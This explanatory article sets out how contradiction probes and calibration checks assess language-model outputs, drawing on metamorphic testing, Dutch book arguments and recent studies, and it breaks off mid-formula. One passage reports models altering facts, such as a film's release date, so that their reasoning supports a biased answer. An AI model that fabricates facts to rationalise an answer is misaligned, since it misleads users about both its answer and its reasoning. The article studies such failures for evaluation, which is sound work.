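# Contradiction probes and confidence calibration in assessing AI model outputs

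## What the two checks are and the terms they use

Contradiction probes and calibration checks test the answers of AI models, chiefly language models such as those behind chatbots. In a contradiction probe, a tester asks a model several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be true. In a calibration check, a tester compares the confidence attached to a model's answers with how often those answers are right. Both checks help people judge whether to rely on a model, but they need different evidence and catch different faults.

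Suppose a model reads a document and assigns a probability of 0.7 to the statement "the claim is supported". In a separate request about the same document and claim, it assigns 0.6 to "the claim is not supported". *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses this pair of numbers to illustrate a fault that ordinary scores for accuracy and calibration can miss. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.3. The inconsistency is visible without opening the document, but the sum doesn't show which number is wrong. The 0.7 may be sensible and the 0.6 far too high, or the reverse, or both may be poor.

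Because of this fault, a program that acts on any probability above 0.5 would treat the claim as supported or unsupported depending on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues observed the fault when they gave 480 such pairs, each a statement and its negation, to Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download. The model rejected both the statement and the negation in 196 pairs, based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply.

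The truth of this one claim reveals little about whether the 0.7 is well calibrated. If the document supports the claim, a probability of 0.95 would have looked even better, and if it doesn't, that proves little, because three in ten claims given 0.7 should turn out to be unsupported. The tester has to collect many claims to which the model gave about 0.7, check each one, and count how many are supported. Even 100 claims allow only a rough judgment, because with perfect calibration the number supported would usually fall between 61 and 79 by chance.

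### How a model answers and how a tester marks the answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one and adds it to the text. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The software almost always picks the most probable token when the temperature is near zero, and picks unlikely tokens more often as it rises. Two calls with the same question can therefore differ at an early token and end in different answers.

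This randomness complicates both checks. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that it comes from the sampling procedure and not from any uncertainty about the world, so treating variation between answers as doubt is an assumption. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) add in *Consistency in Language Models* that a high temperature can make a model look more inconsistent than it is, because it introduces tokens that the model would normally be unlikely to produce. Answers can vary even without a high temperature. Li and colleagues sent identical requests twice to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The two answers matched exactly in only 39.1% of cases, though they differed by just 0.012 on average. Noise of that size could explain why a pair of probabilities adds up to 1.01, but could not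 plausibly explain a sum of 1.3.

Calibration checks also need correctness labels, which record whether each answer is right. The tester gets these by comparing the answer with a reference answer or, for a forecast, by waiting for the outcome. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used such labels to test eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On multiple-choice questions, they counted an answer as right when the option with the highest stated probability matched the reference. For another test, they took 2,000 ready-made answers, half deliberately false, and asked the models only how likely each was to be correct, so the labels existed before any model replied.

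Labels can also be unreliable. One of the datasets that Li and colleagues used records how 100 people classified the relation between two sentences, choosing from three options. On the typical item in their sample, these people disagreed slightly more than if they had split evenly between two of the options. A tester who marks a model against the majority vote on such an item is measuring agreement with the majority, which is a weaker standard than truth.

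Finally, the tester needs a confidence for each answer, and there are three common ways to get one:

- Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that the model reports in words or numbers, as with a prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) that offers ten phrases, among them "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7.
- Token confidence is a score that the tester computes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.
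- Agreement confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree, so that a model which names the same city in 12 of 16 runs gets 0.75.

Agreement confidence is coarser when there are fewer repeats. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares each answer with three further samples, so its agreement confidence can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. The three kinds of confidence can also differ for the same answer, so a calibration result applies only to the combination of a model and a way of reading its confidence.

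### Accuracy, consistency, coherence, calibration, discrimination and reliability

In conversation these words run together. In testing they name different properties, and a model can have almost any of them without the others.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Consistency means giving compatible answers to repeated or related questions. This definition is loose, but there is no better one in the literature. Novikova and colleagues reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Coherence is stricter and applies to probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent when all of them fit one probability distribution, which the 0.7 and 0.6 in the opening case do not. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence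 ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The table below describes five imaginary models. Each judges the same 100 claims, of which 70 are in fact supported, and then judges the denial of each claim in a separate request. Unless the table gives another figure, the probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1.

| Imaginary model | Confidence in its answers | Right answers | Consistent | Coherent | Calibrated | Discriminates |
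|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 99% every time | 0 of 100 | Yes | Yes | No | No right answers to rank |
| Overconfident | 99% every time | 90 of 100 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uniform | "Supported" at 70% for every claim | 70 of 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contradictory | "Supported" at 70% for every claim, "not supported" at 60% for every denial | 70 of 100 on the claims | No | No | On the claims only | No |
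| Underconfident | 70% when right, 60% when wrong | 90 of 100 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The always-wrong model would pass every contradiction probe that compares claims with their denials, because its errors are consistent with each other. Those errors can be found only by checking its answers against labels.

The overconfident model gives better answers than most of the others, but its confidence is nine percentage points too high. Overconfidence here means average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. Nine points is realistic, since Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across eleven models from 2024 and 2025.

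The underconfident model has the same 90 right answers as the overconfident one, but someone who checks by hand every answer below 65% confidence would catch all ten of its errors with ten checks. No cut-off helps with the overconfident model, and finding its ten errors could mean checking all 100 answers. Discrimination can matter more than calibration for deciding what to check.

The uniform model is adapted from an example that Matta and colleagues use to argue against relying on calibration alone. Its 70% confidence is exactly right on average but useless for picking out doubtful answers. Its calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 50 of the claims are about medicine, with 25 supported, and 50 are about geography, with 45 supported. Then 70% is 20 points too high for medicine and 20 points too low for geography, so the model is badly overconfident for a user who asks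 only about medicine.

The contradictory model gives the same answers to the 100 claims as the uniform model, so an evaluation that asks each question in only one form cannot distinguish them. If the tester also asks about the denials, the contradiction appears. With labels, the tester can also see a calibration failure, since the model assigns 60% probability to the denials, only 30% of which are true.

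The table has no column for reliability because 100 answers cannot establish it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines a system as reliable when it performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and when there is clear evidence that it does. Average accuracy on a benchmark leaves out the period, the conditions and often the function. The paper also counts a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer or calls in a person.

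In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, meaning a limit on how much harm a failure does. They argue against using accuracy as the only measure because it cannot distinguish a system that fails on specific, foreseeable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Calibration and discrimination both fall under predictability, so the two checks provide part of the evidence for reliability but none about safety.

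### Where the checks come from

Contradiction probes have a close ancestor in software testing. Testers usually check a program's output against the right answer, but often nobody knows the right answer. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building a new input from one the program has already handled, then checking a relation that the two outputs must satisfy. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. Confirming that a route is the shortest is hard in a large network, but the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can therefore swap the two points and run the program again, and a different distance reveals a bug.

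In another example from Chen and colleagues, a program searches a sorted list but skips one entry by mistake. It returns the right position for 25 in a list of seven numbers, but fails to find the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40. Because a faulty procedure can produce a correct answer, they built new tests from cases that had already passed.

The idea of coherence dates from the late 1920s, when the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey independently treated a person's probabilities as the odds at which that person would bet. De Finetti called probabilities coherent if no combination of such bets guarantees a loss. The rules for adding probabilities follow from that requirement.

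Calibration comes mainly from weather forecasting. Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) at the US Weather Bureau, after more than half a century of argument over how to grade forecasts. Brier worried that forecasters would try to improve their scores by predicting something other than what they expected, and proposed a score for probability forecasts that rewards honest probabilities, now known as the Brier score. The same paper groups 85 forecasts by the stated probability of rain and compares that probability with how often it rained in each group, which is still the basic form of a calibration check.

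In the 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid gave the definition of calibration that the AI literature still cites: in the long run, 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30% probability should occur. Dawid noted that experienced weather forecasters were generally well calibrated. He also noted that some people call this property "reliability", a much narrower meaning than engineers give the word.

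Dawid then proved that a coherent forecaster who makes a new forecast each day, knowing how the earlier ones came out, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Real forecasters often are not well calibrated, and Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence. For anyone testing a model, this means that coherent probabilities come with an expectation of calibration, but that expectation can be wrong.

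### When people cannot check the answers one by one

There are often too many outputs to check. Chen and colleagues observed in 1998 that this is why nobody normally verifies the outputs of software in daily use. AI models have made the problem familiar to ordinary users. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, whose most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying what a model produces. Confidence that discriminates well would reduce that work by directing people to the answers that most need checking.

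Sometimes people cannot check a model's output because the model surpasses them at the task. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose a way to evaluate such models, which they describe as a kind of metamorphic testing. For example, Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, estimates the chance of winning from each position, and no human can confirm its estimates. But some changes to a position, such as swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move, do not alter the chances, and even a beginner can see why. Fluri and colleagues found rare positions in which rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate by as much as 69%. At least one of the two estimates had to be badly wrong, though the contradiction did not show which.

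A calibration check cannot test such cases directly. The tester has to label the answers that somebody can mark, or wait for outcomes, and then assume that confidence behaves the same way on the rest. The medicine and geography example shows why that assumption may not hold, and hard questions are the most likely to lack labels. A contradiction probe doesn't need this assumption, but it catches only errors that conflict with another answer. A model that gave consistent but wrong answers to questions nobody can mark could pass the probe without those answers ever being checked for calibration.

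## What a contradiction between answers proves

Fluri and colleagues wrote down the general rule behind contradiction probes. The tester picks inputs x₁, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P. The true answers y₁, …, yₙ may be unknown, but if P holds for the inputs, another relation, Q, must hold for the true answers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The tester then puts every input to the model and checks whether the model's own answers satisfy Q.

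Suppose the inputs are "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" P is the relation between a comparison and its reverse. The rivers differ in length, so Q requires one yes and one no. A model that answers yes to both violates Q. True answers always satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. This argument doesn't depend on which river is longer, so it works without labels but cannot show which answer is wrong.

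A contradiction sometimes also shows how many answers are wrong. If a model says yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, exactly one answer is wrong, whichever river is longer. If it contradicts itself on a quarter of such pairs, at least an eighth of its answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 87.5%. The tester can work this out without checking any river's length. Open questions give looser limits. Suppose a model names one city as a country's capital in three wordings of the question and another city in a fourth. One answer is wrong if the majority answer is right, three are wrong if the other answer is right, and all four are wrong if neither city is the capital. The contradiction alone gives no reason to favour the majority answer.

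A contradiction also gives no reason to trust the answer to the original question over the answer to the altered one. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using labelled questions. The answers broke the rule and the original answer was wrong in about 10% of the tests, while in another 11% they broke the rule although the original answer was right. A tester who always blamed the original answer would have been mistaken in about half of these cases. A violation doesn't show what to repair either. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a place in the code, but the cause of a model's failure may lie in billions of parameters.

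The proof also assumes that the inputs stand in relation P, that the rule holds, and that the tester reads the answers correctly. These conditions are easy to meet in arithmetic. Since x² = (−x)², a program that returns different squares for 3 and −3 has a bug. In ordinary language, a reworded question may mean something slightly different, so two different answers can both be right. Fluri and colleagues therefore preferred rules that always hold, accepting that they would find fewer errors. Passing such a check proves much less than failing it. In 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the answers satisfied the rule even though the original answer was wrong.

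### Kinds of probe and how testers build them

The table gives an example of each main kind, most of them adapted from Fluri and colleagues. The comparison of areas comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), and the comparison of populations comes from *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

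| Kind of probe | Related questions | What the true answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports by 2035? Before 2035, will the Cavendish share of those exports drop under 50%? | Same answer |
| Negation | Will women hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035? Will women hold half or fewer? | One yes, one no |
| Reversed comparison | Is Lota, Chile, larger in area than Buffalo, New York? Is Buffalo larger than Lota? | One yes, one no |
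| Entailment | Will Argentina win the tournament? Will Argentina survive the group stage? | A yes to winning requires a yes to surviving |
| Monotonic sequence | How many people will have climbed Everest by 2028? By 2032? By 2036? | The number never falls |
| Component facts against a comparison | What is the population of France? Of Germany? Which country has more people? | The country named has the larger figure |

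To build a probe, the tester writes related questions, checks that they are related as intended, asks them in separate sessions and compares the answers. Checking the relation takes the most work. Arcuschin and colleagues started from a collection of facts about places, books, films and people. They removed ambiguous names and kept only entities whose values they could find in at least two sources. They then paired entities whose values were close enough to make the question hard but far enough apart to give it a clear answer. A language model screened each question for ambiguity, then checked that answering yes to both questions in a pair, or no to both, would be contradictory. Three of the researchers read samples and tightened the screening over five rounds, which left 4,834 pairs of questions.

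Separate sessions matter because in a single conversation the model's earlier answer would be in its context, and the model might repeat that answer for consistency or revise it on reflection. The test would then not measure whether the model answers both questions correctly when each is asked alone.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tried the method in 2023 on three tasks where answers are hard to mark. For chess, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns, in which rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect the outcome. They showed each position to Leela Chess Zero in several orientations. The program rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

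The researchers found more of the worst failures by using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that have produced the largest disagreements so far. Compared with random sampling, it raised the share of positions with differences above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%, but lowered the share with differences above 0.05 from 15.0% to 8.9%. A violation rate therefore depends on how the tester chose the inputs as well as how good the model is, and it doesn't measure how often the model errs in normal use.

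Some of these contradictions had practical consequences. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The move allowed White to force checkmate, so playing it would have been a blunder.

The team used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted any violation above 0.2 as strong.

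| Probe | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonic sequence | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |

To make the models more consistent, the researchers also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, but that is a change from 13 questions to 18 and could be chance. The experiment provides no evidence that a model trained or prompted to pass one kind of probe will do better on another.

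The bail experiment used records of 1,560 real suspects. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to each suspect and to invented suspects who were identical except for a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Lawyers may disagree about the right decision in any of these cases. The contradiction proves an error only to someone who accepts that more crimes cannot make bail more appropriate. That rule is itself a legal and moral judgment, but almost everyone would accept it.

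### Contradictions in later language models

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 are several generations old, and later models contradict themselves less on simple comparisons, though the rate varies widely. Arcuschin and colleagues asked fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 each question ten times, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They flagged a pair of questions only if the share of right answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two directions and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance.

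The reasoning in the flagged pairs usually looked plausible. Often the model changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film a different release date in each answer, so that both answers came out as yes. Arcuschin and colleagues think that a bias towards yes or no determines the answer and the model then produces reasons for it. They acknowledge that changing the order of the names might instead change which facts the model retrieves. That could explain many of the cases, but not those in which the model cites the same facts both times and argues from them differently, which made up 18% of flagged pairs for the typical model.

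Replacing a statement with a logical equivalent causes more errors than changing its style. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* and reworded each in four ways. GPT-5.4-mini, without extra reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. It scored 98.7% when the questions were put in the passive voice, but 72.4% when statements like "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" were replaced with the equivalent "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". With high reasoning effort, the share of questions with all five versions right rose to 85.4%.

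This score counts some failures that are not contradictions. On the questions about "all" and "some", the larger GPT-5.4 got all five versions right 92% of the time without extra reasoning, but 20% of the time with it. With extra reasoning, it replied "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250, and was wrong every time. A model that answers yes to one version and "Cannot be determined" to another is inconsistent, but it hasn't asserted both a claim and its denial. A user would probably prefer this failure to a contradiction, since it gives some warning.

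In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the tester knows which answer is wrong. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as one about the capital of Spain, and inserted a negation. Any city except Madrid correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yet the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. The six open models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer, so a model can be right and confident about a fact but still contradict it.

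Few people would ask such a question, so a model might be treating the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of the open models and found evidence for a different explanation, in which the negation weakens the model's retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative in the same category, such as "Paris". When the weakening is too slight, the model still answers "Madrid".

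### When the facts are right and the comparison is wrong

Checking a model's comparison of two items against its answers about the underlying facts can help locate an error. Lehmann and colleagues asked ten fairly small open models for figures such as river lengths and populations, and separately asked which of two items was larger. Ranking the items by the models' figures was correct more often than the models' direct comparisons were.

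The order of the two names misled the models most. The smallest Qwen model in the study was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Fame had a weaker but steady effect, as models tended to choose the better-known item as the larger. When Lehmann and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the comparisons agreed with the numbers more often.

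*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in much stronger models. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. The model is given only the two names to choose between and has no web access. In separate requests, the researchers asked about the deciding fact for each scientist.

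Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low reasoning effort, answered both factual questions correctly for 76.34% of the pairs. In 18.99% of those cases it still chose the wrong scientist. At high effort the figure fell to 2.62%. The other models differed in how much the extra effort helped:

| Model | Wrong choice despite both facts right, low effort | Same, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.99% | 2.62% |
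| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.46% | 6.04% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01% | 2.59% |

Without labels, a tester would know only that the two facts and the choice could not all be right. Hu and colleagues had labels for all three, so they could tell that the choice was wrong. To explain the error, they propose that a strong association from training, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can outweigh a condition in the question that rules Einstein out, but they could not inspect the training data to confirm this. A simple preference for famous names does not fit their results, because every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Gemini also helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may make it look more reliable than it is.

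### Finding contradictions in free text

A program can easily compare two numbers or two yes-or-no answers, but in a long report the tester first has to find the statements that conflict. Two common tools for this are inference classifiers and model judges. An inference classifier is a model trained to label a pair of sentences as a contradiction, an entailment (one follows from the other) or neither. A model judge is a general language model asked whether both statements can be true.

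In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), Mündler and colleagues provoked contradictions by having a model write two sentences for the same place in a text. They then asked a second model whether the sentences conflicted, and removed any conflict. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a review, reports an F1 score of about 80% for their detection method. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged contradictions that are real, with recall, the share of contradictions found.

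Long documents require many comparisons, since 200 sentences form 19,900 pairs. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) compared each sentence only with the five most similar ones. They planted contradictions in 50 invented legal documents and searched for them with an inference classifier and then a model judge. Inference classifiers are fast, but superficial patterns can mislead them, while a model judge reasons better but costs more. GPT-4o therefore judged only the pairs that the classifier had labelled contradictory or classified with low confidence. When the two tools disagreed, the verdict with the higher confidence was used.

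Human reviewers who rated the documents noticed only 43% of the planted contradictions. When annotators judged pairs of sentences that the software had flagged, they agreed about 95% of the time. A tester can therefore get fairly dependable human verdicts on flagged pairs, but human readers may not catch the contradictions that the software misses.

Planted contradictions may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with contradictions that a language model had inserted, and every system did worse on real mistakes. People who examined 50 of the insertions found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to spot. For the same reason, any detection score based on planted contradictions may overstate how well a system finds natural ones.

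Judges also raise false alarms. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examined 100 false alarms from each of several models checking summaries against their sources. Some judges missed a statement in the source or failed to make a simple deduction from it. Others reported a conflict over information that appeared in neither text.

### False contradictions and other hard cases

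Cho and colleagues examined 967 apparent contradictions by hand and judged 62% of them genuine. Most of the false alarms came from a rewording that changed the question too much or too little. One test was meant to add a harmless spelling mistake, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from how the answers were compared. A model asked about the relationship between Charles I and Charles II may reply "son" one time and "successor" another, and a program that allows only one answer will report a conflict.

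Ambiguous wording has the same effect. In early versions of their work, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged between 3.2% and 19.6% of pairs, depending on the model. After they removed ambiguous questions, the range was 0.04% to 13.5%. One of them reviewed a sample and judged that about 2% of the remaining pairs were still ambiguous, which would be roughly 97 of the 4,834. Ambiguity could therefore account for every flagged pair in the best models, but only a small part of the 650 or so from GPT-4o-mini.

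Context can also make two statements compatible. "The shop is open" and "the shop is closed" conflict only if they refer to the same shop at the same time. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which a model writes an explanation to reconcile two statements that a judge has labelled contradictory, and the judge then labels them again with the explanation added. A tester could use the same procedure to pick out flagged contradictions that need a closer look, but would need to use it with restraint, because a sufficiently inventive explanation can reconcile almost anything.

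Vague words are harder to deal with, because redrafting the question doesn't remove the problem. A person of average height is arguably neither tall nor short, so answering no to both "Is this person tall?" and "Is this person short?" is not a contradiction. Even "tall" and "not tall" cause difficulty, since some people would decline to apply either to a borderline case. Rules that an answer should stay the same can fail in a similar way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a reasonable rule that replacing a word with a suitable synonym should not change whether a text counts as positive or negative. But Cho and colleagues point out that if the model scores how positive the text is, changing "great" to "superb" may properly raise the score.

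Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again said no, this time because "south of" means little for places on different continents. The two answers are compatible if the phrase really has no meaning at that distance, but the reasons conflict, since the first relies on a comparison that the second rejects. To test whether such vagueness explained their results, the researchers made 2,650 new pairs of places that differed in latitude but hardly in longitude, or the reverse. The main findings held in the six models they tested.

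Negative questions can mislead the tester as well as the model. If the ground is wet and someone asks "Is the ground not wet?", Gu and Chen count "No" as right, but in conversation "Yes" could mean "Yes, it is wet". Asking whether a statement is true or false avoids the problem. Stacked negatives have only one logical reading, but people struggle with them too. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for only half of the questions built on claims like "it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals". With high reasoning effort, it did so for 94%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether a question expresses the same negation with a prefix or with the word "not". These are real errors, but they show difficulty with wording and are little evidence of whether the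 model has the facts about cats.

Unlike ambiguity, sampling noise produces real errors, which a tester can easily misinterpret. If a model answers yes to "Is X larger than Y?" 60% of the time and yes to the reverse 40% of the time, those rates are consistent, yet a tester who asks each question once will see a contradiction in 48% of trials. One answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, but the cause is random variation rather than a bias towards yes or no. Repeating the questions can distinguish the two causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question about the river and the salt flat in 198 of 200 runs, and to the reversed one in 126 of 200. If the contradictions came only from random variation, those shares would add up to about 100%, not 162%.

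However, repeating a test does not expose every false alarm. Cho and colleagues ran each failed test nine more times. The failure recurred in all ten runs for 21% of the violations they had judged genuine and 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad rewording. Those false alarms recurred more often because the faulty question was the same every time, so somebody has to read the questions to find them.

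A change of mind can also look like a contradiction. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 30% chance before a debate and 60% after it, both forecasts may be sensible, because the evidence has changed. If a model gives a wrong date, reads a document and then gives the right one, its answers do contradict each other, but that is no reason to distrust the later one. But if the user only asks "are you sure?", the model has no new evidence to justify changing its answer.

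## Testing whether probabilities fit together

A tester who asks a model for probabilities needs to measure how incoherent they are, because incoherence comes in degrees, unlike a contradiction between two yes-or-no answers. The standard measure is the profit that somebody could guarantee by placing bets priced at the model's probabilities.

### How incoherent probabilities guarantee a loss

For someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7, 70 cents is a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If they also give the claim's denial a probability of 0.6, 60 cents is a fair price for the same kind of bet on the denial. A bettor can sell them both bets for a total of $1.30. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 30 cents either way. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor could profit by buying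 both bets instead.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. De Finetti proved that the probabilities someone gives to a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Coherent probabilities prevent a Dutch book because the prices of the bets all come from one probability distribution. Each bet then has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that averages zero cannot make money in every outcome.

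Conversely, a bettor can construct a Dutch book against a forecaster whose probabilities break any of the rules. For example, two candidates cannot both win an election, so the probability that one or the other wins must equal the sum of their individual probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives them 0.3 and 0.4 but gives only 0.6 to "one of these two wins". The bettor sells the forecaster a $1 bet on each candidate, for 70 cents in all, and buys a $1 bet that one of the two wins for 60 cents. If either candidate wins, the bettor collects $1 on the combined bet and owes $1 on that candidate's bet. If neither wins, no bet pays. The bettor keeps 10 cents in every case.

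### From a sure loss to a fault in the beliefs

The Dutch book argument uses this theorem to conclude that degrees of belief ought to be coherent. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent who gives a claim the probability q should be willing to take either side of a bet on it, at a price of q for each $1 of payout.
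2. If the agent's probabilities break the rules of probability, a clever bettor can choose bets at those prices that guarantee the bettor a profit.
3. Incoherent probabilities therefore leave the agent open to a sure loss.
4. So the agent's probabilities ought to be coherent.

Critics accept the theorem but doubt that an agent must accept the bets, or that being open to a loss is a fault. An agent can always refuse to bet, and a language model that answers questions isn't betting at all. Incoherence can even guarantee a gain if the two sides of every bet are swapped. An agent might also accept each bet separately but not all of them together. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus could reasonably risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both. As the philosopher Schwarz points out, the argument for adding probabilities needs at least three bets, and it is unclear why an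 agent who cares about the overall result should make them all.

A common reply, which many philosophers trace to Ramsey, is that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that exists whether or not anybody bets. Buying a bet on the claim for 70 cents and selling a bet on its denial for 30 cents have the same result: a gain of 30 cents if the claim is true and a loss of 70 cents if it is false. But someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial 0.6 thinks the bet on the denial is worth 60 cents. They therefore consider the purchase fair and the sale a terrible deal, so their choice depends on how the offer is described.

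This reply assumes that the probability of a claim alone fixes the fair price of a bet on it. The philosopher Brian Hedden showed that this assumption already contains part of the conclusion. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and is offered a bet for 70 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true. The bet breaks even on average only if the agent gives the claim a 0.3 chance of being false. An agent who puts that chance at 0.6 would expect to lose 21 cents on average (0.7 × 30 − 0.6 × 70 = −21) and can decline the bet. The argument is therefore weakest in the simplest case, a claim and its denial.

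Incoherence can be reasonable. Someone who hasn't heard that a difficult theorem has been proved might give it a probability of 0.9, which is incoherent because a necessary truth should get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the argument shows a defect in how an agent evaluates options, but only under idealised assumptions about how belief and choice are connected.

It is also unclear whether the probabilities a language model gives are beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute degrees of confidence to a model usually mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, current ways of measuring them may give mostly false results. For example, a model could produce well-calibrated probabilities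 by imitating a well-calibrated person.

A tester can accept all these objections and still use de Finetti's theorem, because the theorem is about sets of numbers. It shows whether the numbers fit one probability distribution, which matters to anyone who relies on them for decisions, whatever goes on inside the model. Without the rest of the argument, the tester can call the model's outputs incoherent but cannot call the model irrational. The tester should also choose events whose logical relations are obvious, so that an incoherent answer cannot be excused by the difficulty of the logic.

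### Measuring the size of the fault

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure incoherence. They treat a model's probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n events as prices, list every possible outcome, and define the arbitrage profit as

max over b of ( min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ), where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

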